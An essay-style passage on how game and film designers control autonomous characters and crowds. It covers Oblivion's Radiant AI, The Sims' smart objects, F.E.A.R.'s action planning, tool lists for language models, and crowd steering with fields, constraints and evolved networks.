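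In GameBanshee's *The Elder Scrolls IV*, the producer Gavin Carter described a milder failure. While preparing a demonstration, he accidentally changed a general package that set when people in a town looked for lunch. Everyone turned up at the same cheap tavern, which had enough food for only a few, and one character began picking the others' pockets before they could eat. Carter's account is especially useful because he knew the cause. Sweetser and Wiles counted it as an advantage of emergent design that one change to a type of object applies to every copy, but a mistake in a shared package spreads just as easily.

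Two other stories are at least as famous, but both go back to a text that gives no source. In one, a hungry guard leaves his post to look for food and the other guards go after him, so the townspeople start stealing. In the other, a man told to rake leaves has no rake, so he murders someone who has one. In another version, a raker has a broom and a sweeper has a rake, and one kills the other for the right tool. McMullen retells both stories but advises readers to be skeptical of some of the stories he tells. He adds that Steve Meister, a programmer on the game, confirmed that the team had to stop certain characters from attacking each other. This makes the murder more plausible but doesn't confirm that it was over a rake.

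In the essay *What was Radiant AI, anyway?* (2025), the blogger Paavo used the game's editing tools to investigate what the released version could do. He found that characters cannot buy things. This contradicts the modder in *AI help* and means that the first option in Game Informer's example, the peasant who pays for his food, is not in the finished game. Paavo's finding deserves more weight because he was examining the system itself, while the modder was giving practical advice. The modder's mistake would be easy to make, since a man eating in a tavern looks like a customer whether or not he has paid.

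Theft is possible. The PC Gamer article gives a first-hand account of a theft in the 2025 remaster, which runs on the original game's logic. A vineyard worker called Shameer, whose responsibility is exactly 30, stole a colleague's lunch.

Murder for a rake is harder to explain with the documented rules. When Find targets an object, the character picks it up, and there is no step for killing its owner. A death could still follow if he tried to steal the rake, the owner caught him and they fought. An onlooker might then think he had killed to get the rake, although the game never selected murder as a way to get it.

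The story of the guard has a similar gap. Characters with low responsibility steal when they need something, but nothing in the documented packages makes them wait for the guards to leave. The looting may have been a coincidence that a tester mistook for opportunism. Nobody can settle this by testing the released game, because Bethesda changed the characters' behaviour before it came out. The rake murder, too, may have happened in 2005 even if it never happens in the finished version.

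### The remedies and what they cost

Pagliarulo said that the developers deliberately toned the characters down because their determination was ruining quests. He argued that designers need some control over their scenarios, and that things go wrong when characters "have a mind of their own". Reynolds had used the same words about his boids almost twenty years earlier.

The simplest remedy is to adjust each scene that goes wrong. A designer can give the addicts their own skooma, for instance, or make them less aggressive. This leaves everyone else in the game as free as before. But a designer can only fix problems that testers have found. This approach also adds more settings to adjust by hand, and Ohtimbar shows what can happen when one of them is wrong.

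A broader remedy is to put characters in a shared faction, a group whose members are well disposed to each other. In one of Bacon_'s best-known videos, Rena Bruiant tells the player that she loves dogs while her husband, Rimalus, kills the family dog with a hammer behind her. Rimalus has an aggression of 50, compared with Rena's 5, and Bacon_ explains that nobody had added him to the "Bruiant Family" faction. By adding him, a designer can protect the household without lowering his aggression.

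The skooma dealer's customers would be less likely to kill him if they shared a faction with him. They could still rob him, since liking someone does not raise a character's responsibility. The faction would also suppress fights that the designer might have welcomed, such as a quarrel over a bad batch.

Bethesda made the most important characters impossible to kill. When one of them loses all his health, he falls unconscious and later gets up again. In *Morrowind*, by contrast, the player could kill someone essential and lose the chance to finish the main story in the normal way. The protection works whatever the cause of the attack, so designers don't have to foresee every attack that might come from a quarrel, a wolf or a hungry neighbour. The rule that nobody in the bread village can hit anybody has the same advantage.

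But a quest usually needs more than a living character. An immortal dealer is still no use if he has lost his skooma or run off after a thief. It is also hard to believe in a man who takes an axe to the head and stands up a minute later. *Skyrim* (2011), the next game in the series, added a compromise by letting only the player kill some characters. A wolf or a neighbour can knock them down but can't kill them. This keeps accidents from ruining a quest and still lets the player's violence have consequences.

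Bethesda also dropped the idea of having characters steal from the player, because it would look like a bug. A player who returns to her house and finds her sword gone cannot tell a burglary from a programming error. The studio could have added a clue, such as a witness or a broken lock, but it would have had to do so for every theft. As a result, the townspeople can steal from each other but not from the player. The GamesBeat columnist complained about this, writing that every chest in the game is there for the player.

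He also thought the finished characters seemed "lobotomized" and asked why Bethesda had not included the wilder settings as an option. McMullen makes a similar plea. Both admit that those settings would have damaged the game, and the columnist suspected players would have demanded a patch. An optional mode would have been fairer to players who wanted the chaos, but it would have broken the quests for anyone who switched it on, unless Bethesda rewrote them to work without the missing characters.

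### The goblin wars

One part of *Oblivion* shows how a designer could leave characters some freedom without putting the whole game at risk. Kuhlmann was building a quest in which a settlement is caught between two warring goblin tribes. He already had to write scripts that sent goblins from one dungeon to attack another, so he decided to make them work for every tribe.

Each of the seven main goblin tribes has a sacred staff as its totem. If the player steals one and drops it, the tribe's War Chief leads a party to recover it. If the player leaves it in another tribe's lair, the two tribes go to war. In PC Gamer's *Oblivion's forgotten goblin wars system, which saw gobbos battling each other*, Kuhlmann explains that the goblins use the Find package, which the rest of the game rarely uses. They head for the totem wherever it is and can cause havoc in any settlement on the way.

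Kuhlmann told Eurogamer that he added "controlled chaos" to Bethesda's games whenever he could, a remark that Gamereactor's *Oblivion's goblin wars stretched the limits of the game's systems* also reports. The control lies in how the war starts and ends. A war normally begins only when someone moves a totem staff, so a peaceful province doesn't go to war by itself. According to UESP's *Goblin Wars*, only the War Chief can pick the staff up again, so the raid can't succeed if he dies. The designer decides what the goblins want and who can get it for them, the player decides where they must go, and the journey determines whom they meet.

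These limits made the wars manageable for the story, but they were still hard to implement because the goblins had to leave dungeons that the game had not loaded. In GamesRadar+'s *Oblivion features warring goblins as one quest designer thought turning a side*, Kuhlmann says that he no longer remembers how he solved this, but that it probably took "some questionable designer hackery". He also guesses that the scripts do not update properly when the player uses the Wait command to skip several hours. He had expected the general system to take little more work than the single quest, but later doubted that it had. The team had no time for more systems like it, and the wars still break easily in the remaster.

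### What later games kept

Bethesda kept much of *Oblivion*'s package system. GECK Wiki's *Packages*, a guide to the editing tools for *Fallout 3* (2008), still lists Find, Eat, Travel and UseItemAt. It also lists a new type, Sandbox, which lets a character wander around an area and use what is there. Kuhlmann kept using controlled chaos too, and points to the aircraft in the *Fallout* games and the dragons in *Skyrim*, which run into other creatures at random and start fights that the player can watch or join.

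The personal settings became much coarser in *Skyrim*. Aggression and responsibility, the latter renamed morality, run from 0 to 3, so together they allow only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, compared with 101 × 101 = 10,201 in *Oblivion*. These counts exaggerate the loss, because a character's willingness to steal lunch in *Oblivion* depended only on whether his responsibility score was above 30, and two values would have been enough for that. The more important change is that characters in *Skyrim* seem unable to commit crimes of their own accord, according to PC Gamer.

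One reason *Skyrim*'s characters have less need to steal is that, as DavidJCobb explains in *Default AI packages*, a designer can let a character create "fake" food and eat that instead of looking for the real thing. With this option, all of Carter's townspeople could have eaten at the cheap tavern. It solves more than a ban on stealing would, because nobody goes hungry. It also means that food can't run out, so a poor harvest or an empty shop doesn't affect whether anyone eats.

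Bruce Nesmith, the lead designer of *Skyrim*, disputes the idea that Bethesda simply weakened Radiant AI. In FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025), he says that the later version was deeper and more widespread. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as Radiant AI. In *Skyrim* the name also covers a system that reacts to the player, which Nesmith describes in PC Gamer's *Skyrim's version of Radiant AI was developed from a drawing Todd Howard*. The game detects about 30 kinds of event, such as a theft or a killing, and starts a small quest if the conditions for one on its list are met. If the player kills someone, a relative may seek revenge. So *Skyrim* can react in more elaborate ways even though its townspeople have less freedom to cause trouble by themselves.

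The new system also offered another solution to the problem of the dead dealer. Nesmith says that when the player kills a character in *Skyrim*, a relative can take over that person's role or quest. The death then has consequences, but the player can still continue. This works only if the quest requires someone to fill a role, such as selling skooma, and not a particular person, such as the only one who knows a secret.

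### What players could see

In UESP's *Oblivion Fan Interview* in December 2004, more than a year before the game's release, executive producer Todd Howard described a test his team had set itself. In *Morrowind*, a character named Fargoth sneaks out to hide a ring in a tree stump. That scene had needed a lot of scripting, and the team wanted such things to happen without any. Howard said that it worked, but that without an explanation "you would have never noticed", or it would have looked very odd. The team was now trying to make the behaviour easier for players to notice.

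It only partly succeeded. When McMullen saw the crouching pickpocket, he first suspected a bug and then a quest he had triggered by accident. Either guess was reasonable, since designers can make any character sneak by adding an option to his package. The GamesBeat columnist played for more than 200 hours and could readily recall only one strange incident, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest.

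Geography explains some of this, since a player who is near ten of the 1,000 characters at any moment misses what the other 99 per cent are doing. The goblin wars were easy to miss for the same reason. Gamernet's *Inside the unpredictable goblin wars of The Elder Scrolls 4* describes a war that began and ended while the writer was elsewhere. According to a comment in UESP's *Oblivion talk:Goblin Wars* (2013), editors had merged an earlier page on the wars into another, apparently because several of them could find no trace of the system in the editing tools. As late as December 2022, GGRecon's *Oblivion Player Discovers Secret Race War Mechanic Nearly Twenty Years Later* (2022) treated a video about the wars as a discovery, although the official strategy guide had described them all along.

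Players also see actions without seeing the reasons for them. The skooma dealer's death made sense to anyone who knew that his customers had run out of skooma, but the player found only a body. Bethesda therefore got a broken quest and little benefit from the addicts' freedom, because players couldn't appreciate a motive they didn't know about. That freedom would have added more to the game if an addict had first begged the player for skooma, or if a neighbour had seen the killing and talked about it.

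Nesmith thinks players noticed Radiant AI in *Oblivion* mainly because it was quirky, and overlooked it in *Skyrim* because it ran more smoothly. He admits he claims this "with or without evidence", and the coarser settings and missing crimes are another possible reason. But his favourite example from *Oblivion* shows how little it can take to make a character's purpose visible. During a serious conversation in a temple, a guard ran past in the background, chasing a deer and shouting "You can't get away with that!"

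## Control through objects and lists of permitted actions

The townspeople of *Oblivion* mostly got into trouble because of how they pursued their goals, rather than the goals themselves. A hungry man, for example, could be killed for stealing his lunch. A designer can prevent this by restricting what the world lets characters do, without changing how they think. The American studio Maxis took this approach in *The Sims* (2000), where the player looks after a household of characters called Sims, who also act on their own. A hungry Sim can choose only from the actions that objects in the house offer, so it can't steal food unless an object offers theft as an action.

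### Objects that carry their own instructions

A fridge in *The Sims* contains everything a Sim needs in order to use it. As Forbus and Wright explain in *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (2001), each action that an object offers has three parts:

- A procedure gives the steps and animations.
- A check determines whether the action is available at the moment.
- A set of advertisements gives the number of points the action promises for each need, such as hunger, energy or fun.

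A toilet, for example, advertises up to 70 points for the bladder. Some offers depend on personality. Feeding the fish in an aquarium advertises between 1 and 11 points of fun, depending on how playful the Sim is.

An object that carries the instructions for its own use is called a smart object. Sims have no instructions for using a shower, so when one decides to wash, the game runs the shower's procedure on that Sim. Designers can therefore add a new object to a finished game, and every existing character can use it at once. Sims are also smart objects to each other. If Sam decides to kiss Mary, the instructions for the kiss come from Mary.

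A Maxis design document from more than two years before the game's release, Doornbos's *Jefferson TDR* (1997), gives the rule for choosing. The program skips objects that are in use and runs the check for each remaining action. It then calculates a score:

gain = happiness with the offer − happiness now

score = gain / (attenuation × distance + 1)

A Sim's happiness is the average of its needs, but each need counts only up to a cutoff, so a Sim who has eaten enough gains nothing from a second dinner. Attenuation is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly an object's offer weakens with distance. At 0, the offer is equally strong everywhere in the house.

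Take an invented Sim with three needs, each with a cutoff of 80, and an attenuation of 0.1 for every object:

| | Fridge | Bed | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need now | Hunger, 30 | Energy, 50 | Fun, 65 |
| Advertised points | 45 | 60 | 40 |
| Points below the cutoff | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Gain in average happiness | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Distance | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Score | 15 / 2 = 7.5 | 10 / 1.25 = 8 | 5 / 1.25 = 4 |

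The bed scores slightly higher, so she chooses it, although food would make her happier. If someone moves the fridge to a distance of 5, its score rises to 10 and she eats first, even though nothing about her has changed.

### Why Sims don't take the best offer

In Doornbos's version, a Sim always took the offer with the highest score. Wright, the game's lead designer, recalls in PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good* that in early versions "almost anything the player did was worse" than leaving the Sims alone. Maxis therefore had each Sim choose at random from its top few offers. If the Sim in the example chooses from the best two, she goes to bed half the time and to the fridge the other half. If she chooses from all three, she watches television a third of the time, although it scores only half as much as the bed.

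As a result, Sims sometimes wet themselves instead of going to the toilet, or wandered off before eating the cereal they had just poured. These mistakes gave the player something to do again. The designers could no longer predict any individual choice, but they still limited behaviour, because every option in the draw was an action that an object offered.

Forbus and Wright's guide, published after the game came out, still describes Sims as picking whatever makes them happiest. The guide was for teaching people to build objects, and it probably simplifies how Sims choose, since the neglected toilets fit Wright's later account better.

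A Sim's day can look disjointed partly because of random choice, and partly because each object's instructions cover only its own use, so nothing connects breakfast with the washing-up. Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog on games and digital fiction, observed that storing behaviour in separate objects "simplifies authoring and reduces coherence".

### Smart objects for virtual humans

Researchers in Lausanne were working on the same idea in the late 1990s. Thalmann, Musse and Kallmann, in *Virtual Humans’ Behaviour*, credit Kallmann and Thalmann with introducing smart objects in 1998. Smart objects were meant to let simulated people with limited senses carry out complicated interactions. Kallmann and Thalmann's *Modeling behaviors of interactive objects for real-time virtual environments* (2002) describes an object by features such as its parts, movements and the places where a hand can grip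 it.

Objects can hold varying amounts of the knowledge an agent needs to interact with them. *From Individual Human Agents to Crowds* (Thalmann, Musse and Kallmann, 2000) distinguishes three levels, using a lift as the example. At the lowest level, the agent has to find the call button and work out when the door opens and how to get in and out. At the middle level, the agent reads the lift's current state and decides its own moves. At the highest level, the lift's program takes control of the agent's body and supplies a complete plan for the ride.

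In a simulated train station, the agents accepted the lift's plan because their senses were too limited for them to do anything else, so the designer's control over the ride depended partly on that limitation. The researchers expected a more autonomous agent to check such a plan and perhaps improve it. The agent and the object would then need shared priorities to settle disagreements.

Kallmann, de Sevin and Thalmann also gave virtual humans needs of their own and had them choose among plans stored in the objects around them, much as Sims do. But meeting a need often takes several interactions in the right order. A hungry agent, for example, may need to find a key before it can open the larder. Abaci, Ciger and Thalmann (2006) proposed storing planning data in the objects too, so that a character could acquire the abilities it needed as it went.

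### Planning in F.E.A.R.

In *F.E.A.R.* (2005), a shooting game by the American studio Monolith, enemies decide the order of their own actions. The programmer Jeff Orkin called this method goal-oriented action planning. In an earlier Monolith game, each goal contained a fixed sequence of steps, so when the designers decided that characters should turn on the lights in dark rooms, programmers had to revisit every goal.

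As Orkin explains in *Three States and a Plan* (2006), the new system separates goals from actions. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which it makes true. It also has a cost. The planner looks for the sequence that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost:

cost of plan = c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ)

It uses A*, the same search method that many games use to find the shortest route across a map.

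Orkin's earlier article, *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (2003), works through a soldier who wants to kill an enemy. He can use his gun or a laser mounted nearby. With invented costs, his options might look like this:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw gun | He has a gun | Gun in hand | 1 |
| Load gun | Gun in hand | Gun loaded | 2 |
| Shoot | Gun loaded | Enemy dead | 1 |
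| Go to laser | The way is clear | At the laser | 2 |
| Switch on laser | At the laser, with power | Laser on | 1 |
| Fire laser | Laser on | Enemy dead | 2 |

The planner works backwards from its goal, a dead enemy. Shooting would achieve that but needs a loaded gun, loading needs a gun in hand, and drawing the gun puts it in his hand. The plan is therefore to draw, load and shoot. He uses the gun because this plan has a cost of 4, while the laser plan has a cost of 5.

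Suppose the designer wants to see the laser more often and raises the cost of loading from 2 to 4. The gun plan now has a total cost of 6, so the soldier runs to the laser. The designer has changed the soldier's behavior by changing one number, without writing a rule about when to use each weapon.

But a cost expresses only a preference. If the designer makes firing the laser cost 100, a soldier without a gun will still fire it, because he has no cheaper plan. To rule the laser out, the designer has to delete "fire laser" from the soldier's list. The unarmed soldier then has no way to fight, so he falls back on a goal he can still achieve, such as patrolling, and walks past a working laser while the player shoots at him.

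Orkin showed the same effect by giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat identical goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier fires his weapon, and the assassin drops from a wall and attacks with his fists. The rat only patrols, because its list of actions includes no attack.

Preconditions allow finer control than deleting actions. To have characters light dark rooms, a designer adds an action for turning on lights and makes light a precondition for walking into a room. The planner then includes turning on the light in any plan that involves walking into a dark room. A designer could restrict the laser in the same way, for instance by requiring that no ally is in front of it, without losing the unarmed soldier's improvisation.

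### Plans that players can see

Even with a short list of actions, the soldiers could behave in surprising ways. In one of Orkin's examples, the player holds a door shut with his body. A soldier tries to open it and fails, kicks it and fails again, then dives through the window. Each failure goes into the soldier's memory, and the planner searches for another way.

Players also saw squads carry out flanking attacks, which nobody had programmed. When a soldier's cover no longer protects him, a program that coordinates the squad can order him to a safer position. If a wall is in the way, a soldier who is only heading for cover may come out at the player's side.

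*Oblivion*'s players often missed such reasons, but Monolith had the soldiers talk. A soldier who stays put under fire shouts that he has nowhere to go, so that his inaction doesn't look like stupidity. The program decided what the soldiers would do and then picked lines to match, but one player was impressed that they obeyed each other's spoken orders. Some lines didn't correspond to any action. The last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements, although he can't summon any, and the player assumes that the next enemies he meets are the reinforcements.

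David Graham, the lead AI programmer on *The Sims 4*, says in PC Gamer's *'Sims don't plan anything' says former Sims 4 developer* that he and his predecessor both tried to add planning to the series. Their colleagues rejected it each time, and he now thinks they were right. A Sim who goes to bed early to exercise before work would look broken unless the game showed the reason. He also objects that players want to tell their own stories, and with very autonomous Sims they would be "watching a fish tank". This second objection applies less to *F.E.A.R.*, where the player wants capable opponents and has plenty to do.

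### What a closed list guarantees

A list of actions is closed if characters can do only what is on it. If the game enforces a closed list without errors, an event that requires any other action cannot happen, whether the characters follow simple rules or plan skillfully.

A list of permitted acts limits what a character can do at each step, but it doesn't guarantee that the combined effect will be acceptable. Orkin points out that his planner never produces an invalid plan, such as shooting before drawing the gun, but a valid plan can still do damage. With a list of 20 acts, a single character has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences of ten steps.

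Forbus and Wright disrupted the lives of Sims with a single object, a converted shower called the Joy Booth that advertises large gains in fun, mood and social contact. Families and their neighbours used it so much that they neglected their friendships and lost sleep. In early versions, Sims kept using it until they collapsed. Every visit was permitted and made the Sim happier at the time. The scoring rule considers only the next action, so it did not account for the harm from repeated visits.

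Several characters can also cause harm together through actions that are each permitted. In a house where Sims may light the stove and lock doors, one could light the stove, another could lock the kitchen door from the hall, and a third, trapped inside, could die in the fire, even though killing is not on the list. If the designer forbids locking an occupied room, a character may still block the door with a wardrobe.

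A better rule describes the situation to avoid. For example, the game can refuse any act that would leave an occupied room without a way out, whether the act involves a lock or a wardrobe. If every occupied room has a way out at the start and no single act can change that, the condition stays true however long the game runs. Mathematicians call such a condition an invariant. The designer has to check 20 kinds of act instead of ten trillion sequences of acts, as long as the game carries out acts one at a time and nothing else, such as the fire, can block a door.

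Invariants have limits too. The game can only protect what it tracks, and someone has to think of the condition first. An invariant can only prevent things from happening, so it cannot make sure that everyone in the bread village eats.

### Language models with a fixed set of actions

Developers usually give a language model a closed list in the form of tools. A tool is a function that the model can ask the harness to run, with inputs of a fixed type, such as a number or the name of an existing object. (Some games let the model write freely and match its words to a permitted action afterwards.)

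Regmi and Mousas (2025), in *LLM-Based Authoring of Agent-Based Narratives through Scene Descriptions*, built a system of this kind for short animated scenes. A user places characters and furniture in a 3D room. Each object carries a description of how characters can use it, much like a smart object. The program turns the room into a plain-language description, and the language model returns a list of visits to objects for each character. The instructions to the model include an example in which a character turns on a light and then sits down at a desk:

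| Input | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Light switch | Desk |
| Interact | True | True |
| Duration | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Walking speed | 1 | 1 |
| Pick up and carry | False | False |
| Stay in place, for example to sit | False | True |
| Brief use, for example of a switch | True | False |

A second program reads these values and moves the figures. The model cannot specify an action that the values don't cover, such as petitioning about the price of flour.

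With a fixed list, the possibilities can be counted again. Regmi and Mousas estimate the number of scenes as

(m × v × d)ⁿ

for m objects, v placements of each, d durations and n characters. With ten objects in fixed places, 15 durations (2 to 16 seconds, in whole seconds) and five characters, that makes 150⁵, or about 76 billion. Yet all of these scenes show people walking to objects and using them. Regmi and Mousas acknowledge that the small set of interactions limits the variety of the stories, so a huge number of combinations doesn't guarantee naturalism.

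Regmi and Mousas tested four language models on five rooms, the largest with five characters and ten objects, and ran each combination five times. All 100 outputs were usable. This is encouraging, but even if the runs were independent and equally difficult, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. They also warn of occasional formatting errors.

They also warn that two characters may try to use the same object in a crowded room. *The Sims* handled this in code, by not offering characters objects that were in use. Here the instructions tell the model to keep track of who is using what, and nothing resolves a conflict while the scene runs. The instructions also set a minimum of three seconds for brief uses such as flipping a switch, but their example allows only two for a light switch. Someone would have to write a check for such errors, though typed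 inputs make that easy.

The system is also easier to control because its characters decide very little. The model plans every character's actions in advance, and the characters have no memory and cannot change their plans. A soldier in *F.E.A.R.* who finds a door blocked looks for another way in, whereas these characters keep following their list. A generative agent that chose a new tool after every event would be more autonomous, but its choices could add up in ways that checking each request separately would miss.

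Many agents also need a tool for speaking, and its input is free text. Suppose the baker's only tools are selling, giving and speaking. He can't steal or hit anyone, but he can promise the same loaf to the smith, the weaver and the carter. The game can check that each promise is text, but this won't reveal that he has only one loaf.

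## Steering a whole crowd from above

Weights, personal settings and lists of permitted actions all control one agent at a time. But a film director may need a whole army to cross a bridge within four seconds, or ten robots to survive a battle. Animators have several tools for steering a crowd towards such a result.

Without tools for steering the whole crowd, animators have to edit individual agents, which is slow because the effect on the crowd is hard to predict. Jacka asked an expert, who had built the agents himself, to get 100 simulated mice out of a stadium without a collision. The expert looked for a mouse that crashed, adjusted its brain until it got through, and ran the scene again to find the next one. All the mice shared one brain, so any fix could cause a new crash elsewhere. He succeeded, but found the work very frustrating. The task is harder for an animator who buys a ready-made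 agent, because it may have thousands of rules that somebody else wrote.

### Levels of autonomy

A designer first has to settle who makes which decisions. Thalmann and colleagues distinguish three levels of autonomy, and apply them to agents and groups as well as to objects such as the lift that takes over its passengers' bodies. For a group, the levels look like this:

| Level | The group goes somewhere | The group reacts to an event |
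|---|---|---|
| Guided | The user supplies the positions along the way while the simulation runs | The user reports the event and supplies the reaction |
| Programmed | The group follows a path written beforehand and avoids collisions | The group matches the event to a reaction written beforehand |
| Autonomous | The group perceives its surroundings and finds its own path | The group perceives the event and chooses a reaction |

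They describe a whole simulation as a function of three settings:

S = f(autonomy of agents, autonomy of groups, autonomy of objects)

The formula illustrates that a designer can set the three levels separately. It isn't meant for calculation. In a simulated political demonstration, groups followed programmed routes but reacted on their own when others came near, and individual demonstrators did what their group did. At a simulated party, groups decided whether to mingle or eat, and the table of food then controlled how they ate.

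Many crowds consist of simple individuals under elaborate group control, even though their members appear to act freely. This can save computing because a group can hold one memory or plan for all its members, though Thalmann and colleagues give no timings. The group and the individual can also conflict, as an agent and a lift can. For instance, a demonstrator who makes her own choices may pick a different destination from her group's.

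### Fields painted on the ground

An animator can give a crowd a direction by covering the ground with arrows, known as a vector field. Each agent responds to the arrow where it stands. Jin, Xu and colleagues, in *Interactive Control of Large Crowd Navigation in Virtual Environment Using Vector Field*, divide each pedestrian's movement into an autonomous part and a part that the user specifies. The user sketches velocities at a few points, the program fills in the rest of the field, and the user can adjust the ratio between the two parts. A simple way to write such a blend is

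velocity = (1 − α) × own velocity + α × field velocity

where α is the field's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose a soldier wants to walk east at one metre per second and the arrow under him points north at the same speed. With α at 0.2, he still goes mostly east. At 0.5 he goes north-east at about 0.7 metres per second, and at 1 he goes north whatever he wants. If the arrow points west instead, an α of 0.5 brings him to a halt.

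The artist specifies a direction and a strength, and the agent decides the rest. But the agent normally avoids other people by adjusting its own velocity, so a strong field can also push it into its neighbours.

In Massive, the program behind the *Lord of the Rings* battles, an agent senses a field and follows it according to a rule in its brain, so a soldier can leave the path when an enemy appears. This is soft steering, which biases an agent's next choice without dictating it. Jacka found fields useful for directing a crowd's general flow but imprecise. If the soldiers don't follow the field properly, the animator has to go back to editing their brains.

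Later tools made fields easier to draw. *Directing Crowd Simulations Using Navigation Fields* (Patil, van den Berg and colleagues) lets the user sketch paths in the scene or import a real crowd's movement from video. *Interaction Fields* (Colas, van Toll and colleagues, 2022) attaches fields to objects and characters instead of the ground. One such field makes an agent move behind an object to hide from somebody else. In a user study, people without expertise could add new behaviour this way without programming.

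In *Interactive Control of Multi-Agent Motion in Virtual Environments*, Henry (2016) uses a shape instead of arrows to steer a crowd. The user stretches and moves an outline on a touch screen, and the program assigns each character a place inside it. In his user study, crowds completed tasks more efficiently with this method than with a common mouse-based one.

Fields and shapes are good for telling a crowd where to go, but less suited to a demand such as "ten robots must survive", which doesn't specify a direction of movement.

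### Constraints on the result

Jacka let the user state the result and had a program look for agents that would produce it. A user can require, for example, that a group has crossed a line by a certain time, that one car finishes ahead of the others, that nobody collides, or that a given number of agents survive. Each constraint gets a score from 0 (completely violated) to 1 (fully met). For the number of survivors, the score is

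score = 1 − |survivors − target| / |starting number − target|

If a battle starts with 40 robots, the target is ten survivors and 16 survive, the score is 1 − 6/30 = 0.8. Four survivors would give the same score, because that also misses the target by six.

The program changes what the words in the agents' rules mean without changing the rules themselves. The two-rule soldier from the film battle still retreated when it was 25 metres from the enemy, even with a lower weight on "move away", because "near" ended at 20 metres. If the program extends "near" to 30 metres, the enemy is near to a degree of 0.17, and the soldier advances at about 0.3 metres per second with the same reduced weight.

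To find such changes, the program uses particle swarm optimisation. It tries many versions of the brain at once, running the scene with each, then moves every version's settings part of the way towards the best found so far and runs the scene again. The agents have no information about the constraints and still react only to what they sense. An earlier method by Lau and Kuffner instead searches for movements that put characters in exact positions, and Jacka objected that it produced "zombie agents" with no behaviour of their own.

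He tested his system on 11 scenes with cars, mice, robots and spaceships, and gave it about two hours for each attempt. It met every constraint in seven scenes, and the expert did so in nine. In the stadium it left only two or three of the 100 mice colliding. Neither the expert nor the program could get a flock of spaceships cleanly through a moving wall of asteroids, probably because the ships' rules gave them no way to predict where the asteroids would be, and reinterpreting "near" could not add one.

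A user who sets constraints has to specify what should happen as well as what should not. In one early result, the user asked for cars to approach a narrow bridge without colliding, and the program satisfied this constraint by making them so slow that they never reached the bridge. Jacka fixed this by also requiring the cars to cross a line on the far side.

Meeting a constraint could also ruin the crowd's character, so Jacka asked viewers to compare the altered crowds with the originals. Over nine scenes, he found no sign that the program changed behaviour more than the expert did. In two of them, viewers tended to find the program's version closer to the original, apparently because the expert had noticeably changed the robots' firing range. This is encouraging for naturalism, but Jacka compared the program with only one expert, and a better one might have made subtler changes.

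### Evolving the agents

Jacka's method needs agents that already behave more or less correctly. *Evolving Controllable Emergent Crowd Behaviours with Neuro-Evolution* (Wang, 2015) starts without any rules. Each agent's controller is an artificial neural network, a set of connected units that turns what the agent senses into movement. The connection strengths start out random. The program runs the scene with many networks, scores how close each crowd comes to the wanted behaviour, and makes new networks by mixing and randomly altering the better ones.

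The artist specifies only the score, and evolution finds the rules. Wang made 30 attempts at each of 11 tasks, with up to 20,000 simulations per attempt. These five show the range:

| Task | Successful attempts | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cars cross a bridge | 100% | 25 seconds |
| Two robot armies fight to a set number of survivors | 100% | 7 minutes |
| One car comes from behind to win a race | 70% | 11 minutes |
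| People flee a building, and some die in the crush at the exit | 20% | 24 minutes |
| Two groups of cars pass each other in a narrow alley | 3% | 6 minutes |

Wang succeeded in at least 70 per cent of attempts on nine of the tasks. The alley was hard because the cars needed almost perfect steering. In the evacuation, too many people survived because they tended to escape before they were close enough together to push.

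Wang concluded that evolution was between 2 and 100 times faster than Jacka's system and could solve scenes on which that system had failed. This comparison is unreliable, partly because the hardware and the tests of success differed, as Wang warned. The comparison table also mistakenly marks the alley, a bend in a race track and a spaceship obstacle as failures of Jacka's system. Jacka reported that it solved all three, so quickly that he recorded a search time of zero. Several of the long times that Wang beat came from searches that timed out before meeting every constraint.

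Jacka's approach therefore has an advantage in the alley. His cars already had rules for steering and braking, which the program only had to adjust, whereas Wang's networks had to learn those skills as well. Evolved networks are also hard to adjust by hand, which is why Massive's creator rejected neural networks.

Wang also tested whether a crowd can be both varied and obedient. The agents shared one network, had one each, or used an arrangement in between. Ten viewers rated the crowds from 1 to 5. In the bridge scene, cars with their own networks scored 4.3 for variety but 1.9 for efficiency, while cars that shared a network scored 1.3 and 4.8. In many scenes, the more varied crowds met their goals less well, and some agents went the wrong way or never moved.

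This doesn't prove that variety itself makes a crowd hard to control. Each extra network makes the evolutionary search larger, but Wang allowed the same number of simulations in each case. The labels on the videos may also have influenced the viewers. In the robot battle, a moderately varied army came closer to the goal than a uniform one.

### Choosing among takes

Film studios combine these tools with a lot of hand animation. For the last battle in the superhero film *Thor: Ragnarok*, the effects company Framestore had to show about 2,000 people fleeing across a bridge. Reza Ghobadinic, its crowd supervisor, explains in VFX Voice's *Massive Crowd Control in Thor* (2017) that animating them all by hand was not feasible. The studio simulated the crowd in Massive and placed a few hand-animated characters, which had the least autonomy, in the front rows, where the audience could see them best.

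The hardest shot showed soldiers piling up and climbing over each other in a curve towards the sky. The crew guided them with lanes, sounds and fields, and revised the shot repeatedly to get the shape right. In the final simulation, some soldiers still collided or passed through each other. The director's side approved the crowd anyway, and animators then fixed some of these faults by hand and added characters of their own.

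Repeated simulation also allows a studio to choose a take. It can vary the starting positions, run the scene several times and keep the best result. If each run has a probability p of being usable and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one usable take in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a simulated battle gives a usable shot one time in five, ten runs have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one. If the shot must also meet a second, independent demand that is met one time in five, each run has a 4 per cent chance of success, and the chance over ten runs falls to 34 per cent. Running the simulation several times and choosing a take is therefore a good way to satisfy a loose request, but an exact request usually needs fields, constraints or handwork too.

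Choosing among simulated runs can also keep the motion looking natural. Jacka describes a method by Anderson and colleagues for flocks based on Reynolds's model, in which each bird wanders a little at random. The program generates many possible flights and keeps those that meet the animator's constraints. It favours flights in which the wandering looks as random as it would in an uncontrolled flock.

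If one soldier spoils an otherwise good take, an animator can delete him from the recorded simulation. Everyone else's movements stay the same, and the worst result is a gap. If she reran the simulation without him, his neighbours would react to the empty space, and another soldier might spoil the shot.

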